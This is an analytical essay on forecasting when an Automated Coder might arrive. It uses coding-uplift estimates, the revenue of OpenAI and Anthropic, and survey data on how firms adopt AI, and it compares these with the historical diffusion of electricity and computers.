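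They attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI can't easily replace. They summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how well AI's output can stand in for human effort. At 1, a 1% rise in the cost of one relative to the other would shift the mix of the two by 1%. At 0.25 it shifts the mix by only 0.25%, so the two have to grow more or less together. For a single stage of production in which code (C) and human effort (H) count equally, this elasticity gives

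output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

with everything starting at 1. If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would rise only to 1.26. The equal weights are for illustration, but under any weights more code soon stops helping if people have no more time to check it and decide what to release.

So the 1.3x figure for releases is weaker evidence than it looks that the Automated Coder is far off. As long as people remain essential at one stage, output stays close to its old level however good AI becomes at the others, but it can rise abruptly once AI takes over that stage too. The release figure is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up coding inside a laboratory, where the code for an experiment needs no customers and may run only once. The main constraint there is more likely to be the computing power to run experiments.

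### Extrapolating to an Automated Coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred basis for forecasting Automated Coder. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help.

There is also a deeper reason why the assumption is plausible. Suppose AI removes a fraction f of the time a fixed body of coding work used to take. Then

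uplift = 1 / (1 − f), so uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the ratio of time removed to time remaining. AI has removed half of the time at 2x, three quarters at 4x and 95% at 20x. If the ratio grows exponentially, f follows an S-shaped curve that rises fastest around one half. Many technologies spread along a curve like this. The group's full model uses a similar curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, except that the share can reach 100%.

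The simple method uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts Automated Coder in about May 2028. His overall median was half a year earlier, partly because the doubling time in the full model shrinks as AI approaches full automation of coding.

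He chose 2x as a compromise. He treated METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and also considered Anthropic's 4x and a private estimate of 1.7x from Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all AI research labour. The next table shows how long the method gives for different starting points and doubling times:

| Present uplift | Doublings to reach 20x | Wait at 3.5 months each | Wait at 5 months each | Wait at 10 months each |
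|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 31 months | 44 months | 89 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

With a five-month doubling time, replacing 2x with 1.2x adds a year to the original 21-month wait, and replacing it with 1.04x adds nearly two. METR's second experiment doesn't rule out either speedup. The doubling time matters just as much, because doubling it doubles every wait in the table. The finishing line matters far less. Using the full model's median for Automated Coder, 32x, instead of 20x adds only three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the finishing line is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, for which the finishing line is unknown.

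The date of a measurement also affects the answer. METR's figures describe roughly the end of 2025, but the forecast starts in August 2026. If uplift was 1.2x at the end of 2025 and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 1.6x by August. The remaining wait would then be 25 months, rather than the 33 months calculated without adjusting METR's number for the eight months in between.

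### Whether survey bias cancels out

Kokotajlo's doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x the following April. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the AI Futures Project adjusted the calculation as if the model had arrived on trend, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

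One objection is that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's first volunteers did. The group replies that this bias affects the estimated growth rate only if it has increased over time. For example, if employees always report twice the true gain, the true gains were 0.125 and 1.5, and the second is still twelve times the first.

The reply works if the bias multiplies the gain (uplift minus 1) by a constant. Other constant biases would make the true growth faster than the surveys suggest. If everyone always added 0.2 to their answer, the true uplifts were 1.05x and 3.8x, and the gain grew 56-fold. But the reply supports only the growth rate. A forecaster who believes that employees always report twice the true gain should still start from a lower uplift and forecast a wait that is one doubling time, or five months, longer.

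It is harder to tell whether the bias stayed the same, because so much about the surveys changed. The 1.25x is the median of six answers, while the 4x is a geometric mean. Using the geometric mean of the same six answers, about 1.35x, would lengthen the adjusted doubling time from 3.5 months to four. The questions may also have differed, since by April the staff were comparing their work with having no AI at all, and it isn't clear that the researchers in September had the same comparison in mind.

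Anthropic gives a higher starting point in a separate account of its employees' work. Employees reported using Claude for 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Using 1.5x for 2025 gives an adjusted doubling time of nearly five months, close to Kokotajlo's choice. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project notes that the September participants were among Anthropic's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. If the April group was more typical, the surveys understate the growth.

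Suppose the 1.25x from September was accurate, but the true figure for research engineering in April was Redwood Research's estimate of 1.75x, not 4x. Uplift minus 1 then grew only threefold. On the same adjusted calendar, it doubled about every eight months, and an Automated Coder would be about three years away from April 2026. This assumes that employees judged the gain correctly in September but overstated it fourfold in April. Their accuracy would have had to change a lot in seven months, which isn't absurd if agents had begun doing a lot of work that nobody would have done by hand.

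The method also fails when AI slows programmers down, as it did in METR's first trial. Uplift minus 1 is then negative, and doubling it never brings it to 19, so the method can't be used until AI has begun to help. Just after that point, uplift minus 1 is tiny, and small errors in measuring it cause large errors in the growth rate. For example, an early figure of 1.25x with an error of 0.15 either way could be a gain of 10% or 40%, which are two doublings apart. Later surveys should be more useful, provided that Anthropic asks comparable people the same question each time.

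### From faster programmers to faster research

Even an accurate estimate of how much coding agents speed up programmers doesn't show how much faster AI itself is improving, because researchers still have to choose what to try and need computing power to test it. These constraints affect how much acceleration we should already see and what happens after an Automated Coder arrives, but they have little effect on when it arrives, since its definition concerns programming.

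Redwood Research models progress in algorithms as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If labour becomes four times as productive and computing power doesn't change, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. Redwood Research's own estimate is that labour becomes 1.55 times as productive, which makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

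The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a 4x labour speed-up would make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic is more pessimistic in its system card for Mythos Preview, where it puts the overall acceleration below 2x and estimates that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the reported 4x uplift. Redwood Research's formula requires a labour speed-up of only a little over 5x. The estimates may differ because Anthropic doesn't take its 4x figure to mean that its staff literally work four times as fast.

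Anthropic also looked for the acceleration directly. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances and concluded that those it could identify came from human research, without much help from the weaker models available at the time. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic checked and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what they had claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

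These checks are evidence against the idea that AI was already driving research by itself in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about the following months. Anthropic argued that earlier models would have caused any acceleration in the development of Mythos Preview, so it couldn't be evidence that Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. Redwood Research thinks the opposite follows, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. In July, Anthropic still judged that its newer Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and fell short of its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress.

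The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's November estimate. This is just below the same threshold, so the two judgements are compatible.

The November figure also provides a rough test of the uplift extrapolation, because Kokotajlo chose his doubling time before METR published that figure. Redwood Research's formula, run backwards, implies that progress 1.7 times as fast requires a labour speed-up of about 3.7x. If the true speed-up in April was 1.55x, uplift minus 1 grew from 0.55 to 2.7 in seven months, doubling about every three months. With an exponent of 0.7, the November speed-up would be 2.8x and the doubling time about four months. But if the April speed-up was 2.5x, the original exponent gives a doubling time of about eight months.

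The comparison combines several guesses and covers all research labour, not just coding. It still makes the lowest starting points hard to defend for Anthropic's engineers, whatever was true of METR's open-source volunteers. For uplift to rise from 1.04x in August to 3.7x in November, the gain above 1x would have had to double more than six times in three months. The comparison's implications for the growth rate are much less clear, because they depend heavily on how much AI was helping in April.

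## The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Estimates from surveys and experiments differ widely on how much coding agents help programmers, but customers are clearly willing to pay for them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay for each use of its models (*Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), and Claude Code accounts for much of its growth. Revenue appeals to forecasters because people seldom keep paying for something that doesn't work. A laboratory can tune a model for a benchmark, and employees can misjudge how much time they save, but a company that spends a million dollars a year on AI has good reason to check what it gets for the money. Revenue also reflects millions of tasks that no benchmark covers.

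### The figures so far

Epoch AI tracks the combined run rate of the two companies so that a customer switching from one to the other doesn't look like growth. The first four rows below come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The last row is the sum of newer figures for each company.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
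| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | 2.4x to 2.9x |

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The growth rate in the last row depends on whether the August total is for the end of July or mid-August, but growth was slower than in 2024 either way.

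Unofficial figures can be very misleading when revenue is growing this fast. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer later said it had been close to $50 billion at the end of that month. Using the higher figure would have made the two companies' combined total appear to have grown by about a third since August, when it had grown by about 15%.

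Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, provides firmer numbers. US rules require auditors to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but not the part-year accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in 2025 was about half the $9 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by the end of that year, because most of the growth came late.

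Quarterly revenue shows a milder recent slowdown than the run rates do. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and then $16.96 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so its quarterly growth fell from over 140% to 47%. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If both companies kept growing at that pace, their revenue would rise almost fivefold in a year. But each quarter's revenue covers three months, so comparing the second and third quarters mostly measures growth between mid-May and mid-August. The run rates are more recent and show that most of the slowdown came after that.

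The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the provider's fee as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. Sales through cloud providers made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that fees to these and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Subtracting that amount would lower Anthropic's half-year revenue by about a sixth. The same percentage cut would lower October's run rate from $81 billion to about $68 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's. Growth would change less, with revenue up about 12- or 13-fold in a year instead of 14-fold.

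### What moves revenue besides capability

Revenue can understate progress when prices fall. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did, partly because of lower prices and partly because it works more efficiently. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks to bring revenue back to its previous level, so revenue could stay flat while they got much more out of AI. Advertising can make revenue overstate progress. OpenAI now earns about $3 billion a year from adverts in ChatGPT, and that income depends on how many people look at the product, which is a poor guide to how much of their work it can do.

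Revenue can also reflect the supply of chips. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. A company in that position sells whatever its chips can produce, so a jump in its revenue may only mean that a new data centre has opened.

Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its spending on computing power and infrastructure rose 3.8-fold, and its revenue per dollar of that spending rose 3.7-fold. These two increases multiply to give the 14-fold rise, so roughly half of the growth, in proportional terms, came from buying more computing power. The rest could have come from better models, cheaper ways of running them, or higher margins. After the direct cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. However,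 revenue per dollar of computing capacity fell in the third quarter of 2026.

Competition shifts revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. Anthropic's run rate did nearly the opposite, growing by about $6 billion in August and September combined and by $10 billion in October alone. A forecaster who tracked only one company could have concluded that demand for AI was growing rapidly or that it had stopped growing. Adding the two companies' revenue cancels out shifts between these two largest sellers, but the total still changes when they win business from, or lose it to, other companies.

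### Progress or diffusion

Even at constant prices and with plenty of chips, revenue can grow because models improve or because more people start using existing ones. You and Bye think a forecast depends heavily on the mix, because adoption usually slows a lot after a few years, while better models can keep opening new markets.

The two are hard to tell apart. For example, suppose a product never improves, 2% of its eventual customers have bought it, and the ratio of those who have bought it to those who haven't triples every year. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve.

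| Year | Share of eventual customers | Growth in sales over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 6% | 2.9x |
| 2 | 16% | 2.7x |
| 3 | 36% | 2.3x |
| 4 | 62% | 1.8x |
| 5 | 83% | 1.3x |

Sales nearly triple for two years even though the technology doesn't improve, so fast growth early in a product's life is weak evidence of continuing technical progress. But growth along a single curve of this kind slows every year, while the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic sped up from 3.1x to 4.7x and then to 7.5x. Something besides the spread of one unchanging product must have contributed. Better models are the obvious candidate, although new data centres and new ways of selling could also have contributed.

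Customer numbers seem to favour diffusion. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers who had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900, or 12.5-fold. Quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold over the same year, according to figures in *Anthropic Aktie*, a German investors' article. Revenue per large customer therefore barely changed. However, a firm that increased its spending from $50,000 to $100,000 joins the count without being a new customer, and it may have spent more because the model got better. The share of this year's revenue that came from firms already paying a year ago would be more informative.

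Revenue also lags behind capabilities because AI takes time to diffuse. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. They also think that if benchmark scores and revenue both grow briskly for another year, and the combined run rate passes $300 billion, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities stop improving then.

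### Two readings of 2026

The surge of early 2026 may have been a one-off that happened because coding agents became good enough to rely on around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and customers rushed to buy them. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, which reportedly earned $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, before its growth slowed to 3x in 2024. If coding agents follow the same pattern, AI revenue growth will soon start to slow as it does in other maturing industries, from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20 to 30% of today's technology giants.

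Alternatively, AI may have departed from this pattern because each improvement opens a new market before the previous one has filled up. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have ever doubled it in a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than that at many times that revenue. You and Bye leave the question open and think the answer depends on how many more thresholds lie ahead, such as agents that can take on large projects or automate office work outside programming.

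The figures since August fit the one-off surge better. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic's revenue rose by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second, the first time its quarterly gain had shrunk. Analysts expect its revenue to grow about 2.3-fold in 2027, to $126.9 billion, after roughly 12-fold growth in 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the weak quarter on strong rival models and unpopular releases from Anthropic, mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again. October's extra $10 billion supports his forecast, though it is only one month of evidence. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 14% a month, it would grow nearly fivefold in a year.

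The combined run rate in August 2027 will be a good test. At the pace of the past few months, it would reach $250 billion to $300 billion. If growth has already begun to slow, it should be closer to $200 billion, while another year like 2025 would take it to about $490 billion. The sources of the growth matter as much as the total. If programmers still account for most of it, a large total may only mean that coding agents have spread to more firms. A surge in revenue from accountants or lawyers, soon after a model first became able to do their work, would be much stronger evidence of repeated thresholds. Measuring usage at constant prices would also help, because continued price cuts could slow revenue growth even as customers hand over more work.

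### From revenue to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has turned revenue into a forecasting method. It treats the leading AI developer's run rate as an exponential function of its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points so far. If R₀ is revenue at a score of E₀, revenue at a score of E is

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

The forecaster then guesses how much the leading company will be earning when it reaches Automated Coder, and reads off the date. In the group's model, the index rises 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar lets the forecast adjust when progress speeds up or slows down. For example, if slower data centre construction cut progress to 10 points a year, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold a year.

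The tenfold figure seems too high for a forecast because it reflects Anthropic's growth of about 10x a year, some of which came from catching up with OpenAI. The two companies' combined run rate grew 50-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, or about 4.5x a year. If the index rose 15 points a year over that period, combined revenue grew tenfold for every 23-point rise. The group also expects growth to slow and uses a median of 5x to 7x a year for the current rate.

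Kokotajlo's use of the revenue method gave a date close to his overall median of November 2027. If Anthropic's revenue grows 5x to 7x a year from $65 billion at the end of July 2026, its run rate would be about $490 billion to $740 billion by November 2027. His guess for the leading company's revenue when Automated Coder arrives is therefore probably roughly in that range.

The table below shows the wait, counted from October 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion. The growth rates are Anthropic's long-run 10x, the middle of the group's range, and Anthropic's pace from the end of July to the end of October.

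| Revenue at Automated Coder | Wait at 10x a year | Wait at 6x a year | Wait at 2.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 7 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| $600 billion | 10 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| $1 trillion | 13 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| $3 trillion | 19 months | 24 months | 50 months |

If the threshold is $600 billion in revenue, the slower pace moves the forecast for Automated Coder from December 2027 to early 2029. Three months of data are far too few to settle on a growth rate of 2.4x, but they are a reason to doubt 6x.

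The finishing line is also much harder to choose for revenue than for coding uplift. A research-first forecaster may expect a laboratory to use an Automated Coder internally before customers have paid for anything like it, and so choose $300 billion. A products-first forecaster may think the world will be spending trillions by then. At 2.4x a year, those two choices give dates for Automated Coder more than two and a half years apart, and the revenue data can't show which is right. Using the method therefore requires assuming an answer to much of what the two sides dispute. The AI Futures Project gives revenue less weight than uplift partly because the right finishing line is so unclear. It also warns that the formula ignores changes in margins and in how much computing power goes to customers.

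### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye also make an extrapolation that they call very naive. The two companies' combined revenue is about a thousandth of the world economy. If it kept tripling every year, it would grow about tenfold every two years and about a thousandfold in six, which would make it equal to today's world economy.

This calculation isn't a forecast, because it includes no reason for growth to continue. On paper, any business that keeps growing faster than the economy eventually overtakes it. A restaurant chain with sales of $4 billion that grew 15% a year would exceed the current size of the world economy in about 73 years, but nobody would forecast that from its growth rate. Revenue also differs from economic output, which counts only the value that each firm adds to what it buys from others.

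This calculation is still useful because it limits how long a forecaster can stay undecided. Within six years, either AI revenue growth has to slow sharply or AI has to reshape the economy, whereas the restaurant chain would not reach that point for generations. Each year of tripling makes it harder to argue that AI is an ordinary industry growing unusually fast for a while.

The level of revenue also becomes more informative as it rises. Revenue of a few hundred billion dollars, Christiano's figure, could come largely from existing spending on technology, but the companies probably could not earn $10 trillion a year unless AI were doing a large share of the world's intellectual work.

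### Erdil's revision and the case of narrow AI

The clearest example of a revision prompted by revenue is Erdil's cut to his median estimate of the time until remote jobs are automated, from 40 years to 30. He made it because AI companies were earning more than he had expected around the turn of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate had tripled in a year by then, but it was still only $6.5 billion, a sixteenth of what it would be in August 2026.

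His forecast is so spread out that a little evidence can move its median by ten years. Suppose he had given automation within 30 years a 40% chance before he looked at revenue. Moving the median to 30 years raises that chance to 50%, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

One objection is that even this update is too large, because narrow AI can also earn a great deal. Online advertising and smartphones brought in hundreds of billions of dollars a year without leading to anything like AGI, and a tool that could only write software might do the same. If so, high revenue is about equally likely whether AGI is ten years away or fifty, and the likelihood ratio should be close to 1. Many investors expect AI companies to grow for years and don't expect AGI at all.

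The objection is right about forecasters who already expected narrow AI to be lucrative, since they learned little when it was. It is weaker against Erdil. A forecaster with a 40-year median presumably has a longer timeline partly because he gives some weight to the possibility that language models never become very useful. Strong revenue is evidence against that possibility, even if it can't distinguish a narrow tool from the beginnings of AGI. That justifies a moderate revision like the one he made, but not one that would bring his median down to Kokotajlo's. The objection would be weaker still if demand were broad, because a model that firms paid for in dozens of unrelated occupations, with little special training for each, would look much less like a narrow tool.

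### How revenue pays for computing power

Revenue is evidence of AI progress and also helps pay for it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. About 66 cents of each dollar of sales was left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so Anthropic could pay for most of its research out of sales. Its operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million.

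OpenAI relies much more on investors than Anthropic does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned. Its revenue matters largely because it attracts investors. After sales stalled, OpenAI reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

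Both companies have promised to buy far more computing power than they can afford now. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* puts Anthropic's contracts at up to $807 billion. The five largest contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, which is more than Anthropic's revenue run rate in October. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation.

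A shortfall could therefore lengthen timelines even if it were no evidence about the technology itself. Suppose spending on computing power would otherwise have doubled every year. A permanent cut of 20%, about the size of OpenAI's shortfall, would delay any given level of spending by about four months. A lasting slowdown in growth would cause much longer delays. If spending grew by only 50% a year, an eightfold increase would take more than five years instead of three. In both cases, AI progress would be delayed less than spending, because better algorithms also contribute to it.

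If one company misses its target, others could suffer too. Data centre builders borrow heavily, and Anthropic warns that tighter credit could delay or reduce the capacity it has contracted for, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Chipmakers and cloud providers also plan their investment around expected orders. News of OpenAI's shortfall contributed to a one-day fall of 5.2% in South Korea's main share index, although NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* notes that even a prolonged slowdown wouldn't necessarily mean that demand for chips was collapsing.

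In the short run, weak sales might speed up research. Anthropic uses a single pool of computing power for customers, training and research, and has to pay for much of its contracted capacity whether it uses it or not. Researchers can therefore use capacity that customers don't need. The company would have to cut back only when it signed its next contracts or ran short of cash.

A bad quarter for revenue could take a while to limit the companies' computing power. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June and raised another $107 billion in November, and OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Anthropic also buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of what it will use in 2027 is already on order. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2027 can therefore largely ignore a bad quarter's effect on funding. Several more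 bad quarters would matter a great deal to a forecaster whose median is in the early 2030s, because the companies have yet to raise most of the money for the computing power that such a forecast assumes.

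## Slow adoption by firms and the productivity statistics

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, yet only about a quarter of US firms report using AI. The slow-diffusion view predicts this combination. Whether it is also a sign that very powerful AI is a long way off, as some people think, depends on why firms are slow to adopt AI.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services", and just under 10% said yes. As the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains, this wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the bureau started asking about use in "any business function", and 17% said yes. Anyone unaware of the new wording would have thought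 that AI use had nearly doubled in two months.

The consultancy Kent Applied's running table of the results, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, puts adoption at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The bureau then changed the question again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces this to an executive order that led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

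Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the Census Bureau's results with a survey of workers and a survey of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms' answers to the bureau's survey by number of employees.

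| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, each firm counted once | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
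| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia using AI | Published in early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Part of the spread comes from counting firms in one survey and jobs in another. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers, so if all of them and no others used AI, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% counted by job. But weighting by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial uses.

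Most use is also shallow. Only 12% of US workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey, and the executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. Goldman Sachs surveyed small firms that had been through its training programme, which are probably keener than most. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

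Large companies have moved faster with agents than smaller ones. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the answers down by department. The share of all respondents scaling agents was highest in IT, at 12%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%. So a company that says it is scaling agents is probably doing so in only a few departments.

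### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of the slow-diffusion view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, sets out the four stages in their argument. First, researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models. Developers apply it in products that meet a real need. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms change to make good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" only for this last stage.

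"AI as Normal Technology" argues that benchmarks make the development of useful AI look more complete than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. It tests little of the legal work that is hard to mark.

Turning a method into a product takes time because developers have to learn from real use, as Narayanan argued about travel agents. Much of what they need to know is also missing from training data, either because firms keep it secret or because it exists only in the unwritten habits of a particular workplace.

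Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI use in such fields lags decades behind invention. They also think adoption elsewhere is slower than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made each of those hours 25% more productive, total output per hour would rise by only about 0.1 to 0.9%.

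Narayanan and Kapoor also think each new round of invention needs lessons from the last round of use, so slow adoption holds back the technology as well as its benefits. This is their boldest claim and the one most relevant to AGI timelines. It is much more controversial than the idea that offices take years to reorganise.

Forecasters therefore shouldn't expect economic transformation much earlier because of fast progress on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect jobs to change rather than disappear all at once, with people spending more of their time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. In a discussion with Cotra about companies run entirely by AI, Narayanan said he expected AI to become as necessary to running a company as the internet is now, but gradually, as people moved to whatever tasks AI still couldn't do.

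Second Thoughts reduces the argument to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice people will make to keep humans in charge and limit risky uses. Narayanan and Kapoor both expect and recommend this choice, so part of their forecast depends on firms and governments taking their advice. If companies let AI operate without these controls because it was cheaper, some of the predicted delay would disappear.

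### The long wait for electricity and computers

The history of factory electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

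Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated how long businesses took to benefit from computers. She compared industries over time, starting in 1981, when personal computers went on general sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports her results and counts the same number of years from ChatGPT's launch. The last date below extends his comparison.

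| Years after launch | Effect of computers on productivity | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Slight drag | 2022 to 2026 |
| 4 to 8 | Roughly flat | 2026 to 2030 |
| 8 | First statistically significant gains | 2030 |
| 12 | Peak gain of about 0.6 percentage points | 2034 |
| 15 | Boom visible in national figures | 2037 |

Goldman Sachs attributes the delay to expensive components, to applications such as the internet that weren't very useful until many people used them, and above all to reorganisation. For every dollar of hardware, firms had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data systems and new ways of working. They didn't start spending heavily on reorganisation until the mid-1990s.

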